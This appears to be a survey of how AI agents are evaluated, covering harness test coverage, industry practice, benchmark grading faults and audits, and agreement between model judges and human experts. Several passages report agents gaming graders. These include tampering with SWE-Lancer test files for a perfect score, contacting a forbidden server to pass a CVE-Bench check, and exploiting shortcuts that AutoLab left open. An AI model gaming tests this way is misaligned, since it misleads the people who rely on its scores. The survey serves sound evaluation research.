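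Projects varied widely around these averages. RD-Agent, a research agent with 75 tests for about 44,500 lines of code, had 5% line coverage and a mutation score of 4%. Kimi Code, a coding agent, had 93% coverage and a mutation score of 71%. Xiong and colleagues attribute its lead to a shared set of test helpers that build realistic model replies, replay whole exchanges and imitate the servers the agent connects to. OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent with 57% coverage and a mutation score of 53%, also uses many mocks, but its programmers have to build new ones for each situation.

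The two projects differ in many other ways, but an experiment supports the explanation. Xiong and colleagues built HarnessTester, which has a language model write tests for code that the existing tests don't reach. It instructs the model to follow the data formats and sequences of steps that parts of the harness rely on when they interact, and lets it look up the relevant definitions. They tried it on 250 bugs that existing tests had missed and developers later fixed. Each test generator received the faulty code and the location of the bug, but no description or fix. A test counted as detecting a bug only if it failed on the faulty version, passed on the repaired one and was confirmed by a manual check.

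HarnessTester found 43 of the bugs, at about $1.80 each. The best general-purpose generators, one for each programming language, found two between them. Without the guidance on formats and the ability to look up definitions, HarnessTester found only 15, so realistic test conditions made a large difference. Even the full version missed 207 bugs after being told where to look, so its failure to find a bug is weak evidence that the code is correct.

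When Xiong and colleagues ran HarnessTester on recent versions of the agents, it found 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown. Developers have confirmed 69 of the new ones. One was in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. Before saving a record of its actions, Browser Use is supposed to replace passwords and other secrets with placeholders, but it missed any secret in a list inside another list. A benchmark that checks only whether the agent completed its task on a website would pass such a run.

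An agent whose code is well covered by tests can still do its job poorly. The tests for BMW's driver assistant cover 96% of the measured code, but that figure does not measure how often the real model books the right appointment. Neither Kohl and colleagues nor Xiong and colleagues compare coverage with the share of users' tasks that the agents complete. A team can use coverage to find untested code, but it needs end-to-end trials to estimate how often the agent will succeed.

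### What teams with deployed agents do

Public repositories may be a poor guide to commercial practice. A company can publish its agent and keep its evaluations private, or publish neither. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, asked developers directly between April and November 2025. They interviewed 20 teams and received 306 survey responses, 86 of them about systems in production or pilot use. Of the 20 teams, 17 had written their own software instead of using an outside framework. Hasan and colleagues found their applications by searching for code that imports a framework, so they would have missed such agents even if the code had been public. (Frameworks were more common in the survey, where 61% of deployed systems used one.)

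According to the paper's abstract, 74% of deployed agents "depend primarily on human evaluation". That percentage comes from a question with only 31 answers, and respondents could select several methods. It shows that about 23 of the 31 use human checks, but not whether those checks are their main method. Model judges came second at 52% and rule-based checks third at 42%, and 39% combined a model judge with human checks. Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own professional networks and events, so the sample wasn't random. Even with a random sample of 31, the true share using human checks could lie between about 57% and 86%.

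According to the interviews, experts in the field help to write test cases and judge the agent's responses during development. In production, a person often approves an action before it takes effect. One agent, for instance, recommends fixes for faults in a company's systems, and an engineer decides whether to carry them out. All the interviewed teams that use a model judge also have people review its work. In two of them, the judge rates its confidence in each response, and experts review the uncertain ones. People also check a random sample of the rest, which may catch errors the judge made with high confidence.

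Checking by hand is practical partly because these agents don't work alone for long. In the survey, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, though that figure may already be out of date. An engineer who rejects a bad recommendation prevents the damage, but the team won't know how often the agent is wrong unless someone records the rejections. Engineers can also approve a recommendation without reading the trajectory behind it.

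Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark (a set of tasks with expected outputs) of their own. They relied on user feedback, monitoring of the live system and A/B tests, which compare results from users given different versions. Some of these teams work in regulated fields with no public data, where collecting and labelling examples takes months. One supplier adapts its agent to each client's tools and local ways of speaking, so a single set of tasks would not fit them all. The other five built benchmarks, one from scratch with experts and four from material such as old test cases, logs and support tickets.

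Even a team with plenty of examples may not know the right answers in time. If an AI agent makes a mistake in insurance work, the team may find out only when the company loses money or a patient's approval is delayed. Coding agents are a rare exception, because a team can compile the agent's code and run its tests straight away.

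## Benchmark audits: whether a passing score means the task was done

When a program can check an agent's work, a benchmark's designers write the grader once, and anyone can then score thousands of trials without reading them. Most well-known agent benchmarks work this way, including many that don't involve programming. Several teams have since checked the scores and found that some agents passed without doing the task, while others did the task and failed. A company's private test suite probably uses the same few grading methods, so it is likely to have the same faults.

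### Five ways to grade by code

String matching, the shallowest method, compares the agent's text with a reference answer. If the two must be identical, an agent with the right answer fails if it adds a sentence or words the answer differently. If the reference only has to appear somewhere in the reply, an agent can pass by listing every possible answer, and a short reference such as "yes" is easy to guess.

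WebArena, the set of website tasks, has wrongly passed some answers and wrongly failed others. Zhu and colleagues found that its graders ignore irrelevant material around the right answer. When a task can't be done and the agent should say so, the model judge accepts an empty reply. They estimate that such faults raise scores by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points. WebArena has also failed an agent that correctly listed the five book recommendations it was asked to find.

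Unit tests are a step deeper. Here they run on code that the agent has written, not on the agent's own software. In SWE-bench, the agent receives a bug report from an open-source Python project and changes the project's code. Some tests must go from failing to passing, and others must keep passing. A wrong fix gets through if no test covers the case it gets wrong. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research that found incorrect fixes passing on 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a subset checked by hand. A correct fix fails if the tests depend on a detail that the bug report doesn't mention. (Even a fix that works may be poorly written, and METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that project maintainers would not merge many of the fixes that pass.)

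Fuzz testing replaces hand-picked cases with many generated inputs. The evaluation harness runs the agent's program and a trusted one on each input and compares the results. This works only if the inputs vary enough to expose errors. Suppose a function should return zero for any negative number and leave positive numbers unchanged. If the generator produces only negative numbers, a program that always returns zero will pass. KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write fast programs for graphics chips, varied the numbers in its inputs but not the inputs' dimensions or their arrangement in memory. According to Zhu and colleagues, KernelBench overestimated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. Fuzz tests can also fail correct programs. Two programs that add the same numbers in a different order can differ in the last decimal places, and a grader with too little tolerance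 for rounding will reject one of them.

End-to-end tests go through a whole procedure as a user would. For a shop's website, a test might log in, open an order, request a refund and check that the confirmation appears. Such a test gives a false pass if it doesn't cover the broken branch, such as a refund on a discounted item. It gives a false failure if a page loads slowly and the test times out. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, uses end-to-end tests, but agents could change the test files. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could score 100% without completing any of the jobs.

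The refund agent's end-state check uses state matching. A false pass is likely when the reference state is easy to reach, as it was for the do-nothing agent on τ-bench, the suite by Yao and colleagues. Requests that an agent should refuse make up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. The airline share accounts for the do-nothing agent's score.

False failures occur when a task has several acceptable end states and the grader accepts only one, or when the environment changes after release. Some of OSWorld's graders check for particular elements on live websites, and changes to those sites broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section. Zhu and colleagues report that this lowered the score of UI-TARS, an open-source agent, by 28 percentage points in that section. The loss could be that large only if the agent would otherwise have passed all 13 tasks, since 13 is 28% of 46.

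### How often a failure is wrong

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) directly measured false failures among 150 published runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models judged each run from its reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs without seeing the models' labels, including all 74 on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure.

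| Benchmark | What the grader checks | Failed runs reviewed | Agent had succeeded | Task was broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of the computer and its applications | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | Answer text, page address and page contents | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus visual checks | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | Answer text against a reference | 23 | 0 | 5 |
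| WorkArena | Records and fields in a business system | 24 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 150 failures, 23 were wrong (15.3%, 95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). AssistantBench agents work on the open web, where some encountered a search engine that no longer worked or a CAPTCHA.

A deeper grading method was not always more accurate. OSWorld and WorkArena both check state, but only OSWorld's checks produced wrong verdicts. Much of the difference is probably because WorkArena's tasks end with particular values in particular fields, while a desktop task can end acceptably in many ways. The sample of 24 WorkArena failures is also small. If one in ten of WorkArena's failure verdicts were wrong, a sample that size would still contain no wrong ones about 8% of the time.

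The study sampled only runs recorded as failures, so it can't show how many passes were wrong. Without that number, it can't show whether the five benchmarks score agents too low on balance.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues wrote their checklist so that designers could find such faults before publishing. One of its three parts covers task validity, with ten items on the agent's tools, the environment and how the designers built the tasks. For example, designers should state which version of each tool the agent needs, stop the evaluation if an outside service fails, and freeze the environment at release. Another part covers outcome validity and has separate items for each grading method, such as handling negation in string matching or covering edge cases in fuzz tests.

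The reporting part addresses faults that designers can't remove. Its 13 items include publishing the tasks and evaluation harness, taking steps to keep the tasks out of models' training data, estimating how much known faults change the score, and reporting statistical uncertainty.

Zhu and colleagues audited ten open-source benchmarks that leading AI companies use or that had won academic awards, giving each benchmark one point for every item it satisfied. Seven had faults in outcome validity, seven had faults in task validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Eight were published without acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design. The counts don't show how many tasks in each benchmark were faulty, so a benchmark with one unreliable grader counts the same as one with hundreds.

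### Which faults have been repaired

Zhu and colleagues tried the checklist on CVE-Bench, a benchmark then still in development that tests whether agents can exploit known security holes in websites. One grader took the presence of a certain command in the database log as proof that the command had run, which was not always true. This error raised scores by 32.5 points. Another grader gave credit when the website contacted a forbidden server, but agents could contact that server directly. The team became suspicious when agents kept passing this check in trial runs, and blocking direct access lowered success rates by 10 points. The paper's headline claim that the checklist cut overestimation by 33 points appears to refer only to the first repair.

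The project's code repository, UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, also includes patches for other teams' benchmarks. One stops the do-nothing agent from passing τ-bench's airline tasks, and another is for OSWorld's 13 broken tasks. The repository also contains a proposal to better protect SWE-Lancer's test files. For KernelBench and WebArena, it has only the steps to reproduce the faults.

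*WebArena Verified* describes a later audit of all 812 WebArena tasks by another team, which rewrote ambiguous instructions and replaced the substring matching. The new graders allow for differences in format and check the website's own records when a task should change them. With the one agent the team tested, false failures fell by about 11%. According to the documentation, ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, an agent must now also report what kind of operation it carried out and whether it succeeded or met a particular error. An empty reply to an impossible task should therefore no longer pass.

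τ-bench needed more than the patch, because some of its reference answers were wrong. *SABER* (2025), which proposes safeguards for agents, describes airline tasks with contradictory booking policies and retail tasks that tell the agent to charge "the credit card" of a customer with several. Its researchers released a corrected version. Princeton University's leaderboard uses a different one, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which keeps only 26 of the 50 airline tasks. In some of the 24 that it leaves out, the reference answer required the agent to cancel a flight that the airline's policy did not allow it to cancel. An agent that followed the policy would have failed. The latest edition of the suite by Yao and colleagues, τ³-bench, includes corrections to the airline, retail and telecom tasks, many of them from outside audits, notably one by Amazon.

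Many versions of τ-bench are in circulation, so a score means little unless it is reported with the version used. An unchanged agent could score higher on the clean set than on the original.

### A score that was 53 points too low

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. At the hardest level, the agent must install the necessary software, run the code and answer questions about the output. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42%. Its score rose to 95% after an Anthropic researcher, Nicholas Carlini, reported faults in the grading and ran the model in a less restrictive harness.

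Anthropic describes the new harness and the corrected grading together and spends more words on the grading. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by the benchmark's team, separates their effects. Replacing the team's standard harness with Anthropic's Claude Code raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 42% to 78%, and correcting the grading raised it to 95%. About two thirds of the rise came from the harness. But switching to Claude Code lowered Claude Opus 4.1's score from 51% to 42%.

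The grading faults came from a sensible precaution. The team had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within the range that those runs predicted. When the code gave exactly the same result each time, the range shrank to a single value and the grader rejected small rounding differences. In Anthropic's example, an agent answered 96.12 and the grader expected 96.124991…. Other tasks had more than one reasonable interpretation, and one was impossible because its dataset was no longer online. The team regraded eight tasks by hand and removed the impossible one. (The published percentages correspond to 35 passes out of 45 before the corrections and 42 out of 44 afterwards, so only seven of the eight can have changed from fail to pass.)

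Nobody had noticed these faults earlier because the best agents scored only about 20% when the benchmark was new. An agent loses points to an overly strict grader only on tasks it can do, so the loss grows as agents improve. According to Anthropic, a task that a leading model fails in every one of many trials is more likely to be broken than too hard. A team can check for false passes by running an agent that does nothing and seeing whether it scores any points.

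The corrected score still calls for some caution. The official leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, shows a hand-checked result for Opus 4.5 but not for the agents ranked below it, some of which may have lost points because of the same faults. The corrections also all concern failed trials, and reviewing only failures can raise a score but not lower it. An employee of the model's developer found the errors, although the benchmark's team checked them before accepting the result.

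A grader that is stricter than the task's instructions can penalise models for following them. Anthropic describes tasks by METR that told agents to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it. Models that stopped at the stated score failed, and models that ignored the instruction did better.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was created to fix problems in the original SWE-bench, which had unclear bug reports and tests that rejected correct fixes. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. The resulting set became a standard measure of coding agents. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks itself, gives an earlier estimate on its page *SWE-bench Verified* that 5–10% of the tasks still had errors. UIUC Kang Lab gave the benchmark full marks for task validity on the checklist project's website.

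OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported a much higher error rate. At least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the problems, a fix could pass the tests only if it was written in a particular way. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never used, so a working fix with a different function name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. For example, one description explained a single bug, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

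The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 had struggled with, where faulty tests are most likely. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, which is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. The audit was also better suited to finding tests that reject correct solutions than tests that accept wrong ones, because a problem with lax tests would be easy to pass and so unlikely to be selected.

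The second problem was that some of the answers were in the models' training data. The bugs and their fixes come from public projects, which companies use for training. OpenAI used one model to question three others about the tasks, and for some tasks each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. In one task, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's visible reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software.

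OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and asked other developers to do the same. By September 2026, Epoch AI had labelled it "Flawed". Vals AI, a company that publishes benchmark results, now lists it as archived on its *SWE-bench Verified* page because scores have nearly reached the maximum. The top agent on that page scored 97%. If Vals AI used all 500 problems, that agent failed only 15, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI thought were extremely difficult or impossible because of their faults. Newer models may be better at guessing what the tests require, or they may remember the fixes, and the score doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

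OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but audited that benchmark too after the best models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that flagged 286 tasks, followed by two reviews of each. In the first, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code before a researcher made the final decision, and 200 tasks were judged broken. In the second, five engineers judged each task, and 249 were found broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

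This audit also counted tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the AI agents did so in 4.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so the true share of faulty tasks could be higher than 30%.

Models make audits like this affordable, but people still have to judge whether the findings are right. *BenchGuard*, the tool described in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), has a model check a task's instructions, environment, reference program and grader for contradictions. It also examines records of earlier runs when they are available. Some faults appear only in those records, such as a grader that rejects a correct result because the items are in a different order. Checks can also miss a fault by repeating the mistake that caused it. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) traces errors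 shared by the process that generated the reference answers and the process used to verify them. If a programmer misreads a shop's refund policy, a solver based on the same misreading will reproduce the wrong reference answer every time. The automatic solver that Zhu and colleagues recommend proves that a task can be passed, but someone still has to compare the answer with the policy.

### Shortcuts that an agent has not taken

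A benchmark with clear tasks and accurate tests can still leave an easier way to get a high score. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark's protocol valid if an agent can't earn the score without the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. The protocol includes everything the agent can see, use or change during a trial, and how its work is scored.

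They separate three things that people often run together. An *exposure* is a shortcut that the protocol leaves within reach. An *exploit* is an agent's use of it. The result is *misleading* if the agent receives credit that it would not have earned otherwise. When a comparable score without the shortcut exists, the size of the distortion is

G = S_exploit − S_intended.

An agent that finds the reference answers but never uses them has not distorted its score. A score can be misleading even when the agent has exploited nothing. In one benchmark, an agent read a book chapter and stopped without writing the required summary, and the grader gave the empty submission full marks.

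Shao and colleagues examined all 36 tasks in AutoLab, a benchmark of long research and engineering projects, and found exposures in 24. They traced 11 to the evaluation pipeline. For example, some speed tests used the same data for every timed run, so an agent could have saved the result of one run and returned it in the next. Eight came from hidden state, which is information the agent should not have been able to see, such as the correct test labels. In four tasks the answer was publicly available, and in one the method of generating the data revealed too much.

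The paper's abstract reports "exposures and reward hacking" in 66.7% of AutoLab tasks, but that figure counts the tasks with an exposure (24 of 36), whether or not an agent exploited it. In one exposed task, the agent had to write a fast program for combining two tables. It could have read the expected results, but it wrote a real program without looking at them. Another agent also wrote a real program for a sorting task, without exploiting the flawed speed test. However, an agent that had to search for the shortest possible sorting procedure reproduced a published solution and received full marks.

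Shao and colleagues accept that the scores in the first two cases are sound, since they were honestly earned, but argue that the benchmark is not. An honest run is evidence only about that agent on that occasion. The next agent may search its surroundings more thoroughly, or its developers may have trained it harder to raise its score, and the same shortcut will still be there. The benchmark would then give the same mark to an agent that can write the program and to one that found the answer. If a benchmark is valid only when agents decline to use a shortcut, it is partly measuring their restraint, and nobody can tell from the score how much.

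They recommend changing the protocol as well as forbidding the shortcut. Besides the isolation and clean-up that the checklist requires, they recommend generating new secret data for each measured run and checking the complete output. Epoch AI took similar precautions with SWE-bench Verified by cutting off network access and deleting the part of each project's history that contains the human fix. Because agents improve and software changes, Shao and colleagues recommend repeating the audit whenever the tasks, agents, harness or scoring rules change.

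The argument is convincing for benchmarks that compare agents over several years. It is less clear what should count as a shortcut. An engineer who needed a short sorting procedure would look up the published one, and an employer would approve. The agent's full marks are misleading only as a measure of its ability to discover such procedures. Designers therefore have to decide what they are measuring before they can decide which methods to rule out.

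### From a possible gain to an actual one

Finding a fault in a benchmark does not establish how much any agent gained from it. On τ-bench's airline tasks, a real agent can legitimately earn the same points as the do-nothing agent by correctly refusing requests, so subtracting 38 points from its score would be wrong. Similarly, the 100% on SWE-Lancer is a score an agent could get by tampering with the tests, not one that any company's agent had obtained. The 31 points for KernelBench are better evidence of actual harm, because Zhu and colleagues re-examined programs that an existing agent had written.

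Shao and colleagues had a usable comparison score in only five cases, which they do not claim are typical. Distortion in those cases ranged from 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale of 0 to 1. Similarly, a team that discovers a shortcut in its own suite cannot tell whether its earlier scores were too high until it reruns the agents with the shortcut closed or checks the logs for trials that used it.

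## Comparison experiments: automatic graders against human experts

Auditors look for faults in a grader by examining its code and tasks. Another method is to give the same finished work to the grader and to professional reviewers, and count how often their verdicts differ. This can expose faults that nobody thought to look for, as well as standards that the grader's designers left out, such as whether other programmers can read a fix that works.

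### What maintainers thought of patches that passed

In March 2026, METR compared the tests in SWE-bench Verified with the judgement of maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts. It recruited two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. METR added 31 that had failed, to see whether the tests were rejecting good work.

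The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they do in real reviews, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason for any rejection. Because reviewers are not perfectly consistent, METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

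On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps imply that nearly three fifths of all attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged fewer than a quarter of all attempts. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency.

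METR's margins of error leave out the uncertainty in the 68% baseline. That figure comes from only 47 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between about 15 and 29 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would make the baseline too high and the gap too large. But the gap appeared in all three projects, and neither problem is likely to explain all of it.

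Some of the rejected patches did not fix the reported problem, or broke other code. These were false passes, like those caused by incomplete tests in the benchmark audits. Other patches worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The tests don't cover style, so these passes were not errors, but anyone who reads the score as the share of usable fixes will overestimate the agent. The reasons for rejection varied between models. Claude Opus 4 passed the maintainers' review hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures concerned only code quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than the Anthropic models.

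METR stresses that the agents had a single attempt, whereas human contributors normally get comments and revise their patches. The agents might have fixed many of the faults if they had been able to do the same, or had been given better instructions about a project's conventions. The result therefore helps interpret test scores but doesn't establish the limits of what agents can do. The review was also lenient in one respect, because METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would normally expect a contributor to write.

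METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. Its check of this assumption found good patches on only one of 27 tasks. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found far more tests that reject correct fixes, although it looked only at tasks that a model kept failing. If METR's sample missed such cases, the true gap between test scores and maintainer acceptance is smaller. It is also unclear whether the gap is growing. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points. The difference shrank to 4.1 points a year when METR included only models that had been the best at their release.

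### Writing experts' standards into the score

Few teams can have maintainers review every patch each time they change an agent. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, had maintainers write down their standards in advance instead. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of the company's benchmark, for which more than 20 maintainers helped write 150 tasks, each of which took over 40 hours. Every task has a weighted list of criteria. The maintainer marks some as blockers, which a patch must meet to be merged, and a patch that fails any blocker scores zero.

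Hidden tests check that the code works, and the project's own commands check its formatting. A model judge assesses readability. Another check runs the agent's own tests on the original faulty code, where they should fail, because a test that passes on that code does not detect the fault. A language model can adapt the hidden tests to the names the agent chose, so that a good patch is not rejected over a function name.

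One task asks for a helper function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly used the helper for the first line of a long warning and sent the other lines straight to the error output. The user sees the same output either way, so a test of it would pass. But if someone later changes where the helper sends warnings, the first line will go to one place and the rest to another. The maintainer had made this a blocker.

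Before Cognition accepts a task, the task's author checks whether a deliberately bad solution can pass and whether a good but unusual one can fail. The author also writes four solutions of different quality to check that their scores differ accordingly. A shop could test the grading of its refund agent in the same way, treating a skipped identity check as a blocker and an abrupt tone as a smaller deduction.

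In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a later version that also gives zero to runs that looked up a solution online. Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison. Scores from different versions are not directly comparable.

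No maintainer reads the patches that FrontierCode scores. Based on their own analysis of trajectories, Lu and colleagues report a false-pass rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, but they do not report a blind review of passing patches like METR's. A maintainer might still reject a patch for a reason not on the list. Cognition also sells an agent that competes with some of those it tests, so its benchmark would benefit from an outside review of this kind.

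In the Remote Labor Index, people judge the agent's finished work. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, developed the index with Scale Labs. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that it consists of 240 freelance projects worth $144,000 in total. Evaluators compare the agent's work on each project with that of a paid professional. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they rate the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

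When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent's rate was 2.5%. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's November announcement gives 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If the evaluators judged all 240 projects, 41.3% corresponds to 99 projects.

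Even a high rate would not mean an agent could replace a freelancer. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and relatively self-contained. Someone has already worked out what the client wants, which can be a large part of the job. Human evaluation also makes each new result slow and expensive to obtain, so a team could use this method before a major release but not after every change to a prompt.

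### Agreement beyond chance

Teams use model judges for everyday testing, and they usually check how far to trust a judge by having it and an expert grade the same runs. For example, a shop might do this with 100 conversations from its refund agent.

| | Expert passes | Expert fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 85 | 8 | 93 |
| Judge fails | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 89 | 11 | 100 |

The judge and the expert agree on 88 of the 100 conversations, but a judge that passed every conversation without reading it would agree with the expert on 89. Agreement is high because most conversations went well, so it is a poor measure of whether the judge can recognise a failure. The judge missed 8 of the 11 failures.

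Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement p_e that two graders would reach by chance if each kept the same overall pass rate but handed out verdicts at random:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here the judge passes 93% of conversations and the expert passes 89%. By chance, both would pass a conversation 0.93 × 0.89 = 82.8% of the time and both would fail it 0.07 × 0.11 = 0.8% of the time, so p_e is about 0.835. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.835) / (1 − 0.835), or about 0.27, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge that passes everything has a kappa of 0, even though it agrees with the expert on 89% of conversations.

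Kappa depends on the mix of passing and failing conversations as well as on the judge. If the expert had failed half of the conversations and the 12 disagreements were split evenly, agreement would still be 88% but kappa would be 0.76. A team should therefore publish the whole table, or at least the share of real failures that the judge catches.

Measuring that share requires a reasonable number of failures. Catching 3 out of 11 failures is compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 57%. The shop could add conversations it already suspects went wrong, but the kappa for that sample will not apply to ordinary traffic, where failures are rarer.

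### Which statistic to use

Cohen's kappa is for two fixed raters who both grade every item. Many evaluations have more raters, missing ratings or a scale with several levels. Caban sets out which statistic suits each design.

| Design | Statistic |
|---|---|
| Two fixed raters, pass or fail | Cohen's kappa |
| Two fixed raters, ordered scale such as 1 to 5 | Weighted Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha |
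| Two fixed raters, continuous scores | Intraclass correlation |
| Three or more ratings of every item, pass or fail | Fleiss' kappa |
| Three or more ratings of every item, ordered scale | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Missing ratings, or a varying number per item | Krippendorff's alpha |

Fleiss' kappa allows different people to rate different items, as long as each item gets the same number of ratings. On an ordered scale, unweighted kappa treats a disagreement between 4 and 5 the same as one between 1 and 5. Weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha can account for the size of the disagreement. None of these statistics is meant for repeated runs of one judge on the same item. Such runs measure how consistent the judge is with itself, not whether it is right.

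For Krippendorff's alpha, Caban proposes a minimum of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for safety scoring and 0.80 when the score is used to decide whether to deploy an agent. The same cut-off can be much harder to meet on one sample than another. To reach a kappa of 0.80, two raters need to agree on 90% of runs if they each pass half of them, and on about 96% if they each pass nine in ten.

Caban also surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and related systems. Of these, 26 reported no measure of agreement between raters and five gave only raw agreement, like the 88% above, so 31 made no correction for chance. Eleven used a statistic that did not fit their design, two reported a suitable one without enough explanation, and eleven did everything Caban asks for.

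These numbers do not show how common the problem is in the field, because Caban deliberately selected the papers to cover nine topics, one of which was benchmarks with the wrong statistic. Five of the 55 papers had no ratings of their own to check, and the group of 26 includes well-known benchmarks that grade with fixed rules. To check the coding, Caban had three language models read all the papers. They agreed well with Caban on which statistic each paper reported (alpha 0.83), but much less well on whether it was the right one (0.54). Depending on the rater, between 61% and 84% of the papers did not report the right statistic.

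### How well model judges do

In *ClawTrack*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used an automatic judge to grade each turn of an agent's work. Using a rubric written for each task, the judge scored whether the agent pursued the right goal, worked efficiently, used the information it had and checked its results. Three professionals with backgrounds in software engineering, data analysis and compliance auditing then scored 50 turns from 25 tasks with the same rubrics, which gave 200 scores to compare with the judge's. Kappa between the judge's scores and the professionals' average score was 0.85, and 87% of the disagreements were by no more than one level. Agreement was lowest, at 0.83, on whether the agent had checked its results.

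Kappa among the three people was 0.87, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the judge does about as well as an individual annotator. But they compared the judge with the average of three people's scores, which a judge will usually match better than one person's scores because individual differences partly cancel out. The comparison therefore somewhat overstates how well the judge does. Krippendorff's alpha would also have suited an ordered scale and three raters better than Cohen's kappa, according to Caban's rules.

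A further concern is that the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, drafted most of the rubrics and is one of the models the benchmark ranks. When judges from Google and OpenAI re-graded the same trajectories, the scores from different judges correlated at 0.81 on average. The judges therefore tend to rank work similarly, but the correlation would be the same if one of them scored every trajectory too high by the same amount.

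In *Agent-ValueBench*, Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked a judge the subtler question of which of two conflicting values, such as loyalty or fairness, an agent's actions favour. Three psychologists scored 100 trajectories without knowing the judge's scores or which model had produced each trajectory. The rubrics contained 1,080 items, each worth 0, 1 or 2 points. The judge's score matched the psychologists' exactly on 91.8% of the items, and on nearly all the others the scores differed by one point.

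The most common disagreement was over partial success, where the psychologists gave 1 point and the judge gave 2. This may be partly because the psychologists' scoring sheet required the lower defensible score whenever the evidence was ambiguous, while the judge's prompt did not. A team that sees the same pattern could try adding the rule to the prompt before replacing the judge.

There is no chance-corrected figure for the 1,080 items, so the 91.8% is hard to interpret on its own. The judge and the psychologists also gave each trajectory an overall verdict on whether the agent leaned towards one value, the other or neither, and they agreed on 92 of the 100. Each value came out ahead in roughly 40 to 45 trajectories, so chance would give only about 38% agreement, and kappa is about 0.87. The shop's judge had nearly the same raw agreement but a kappa of 0.27.

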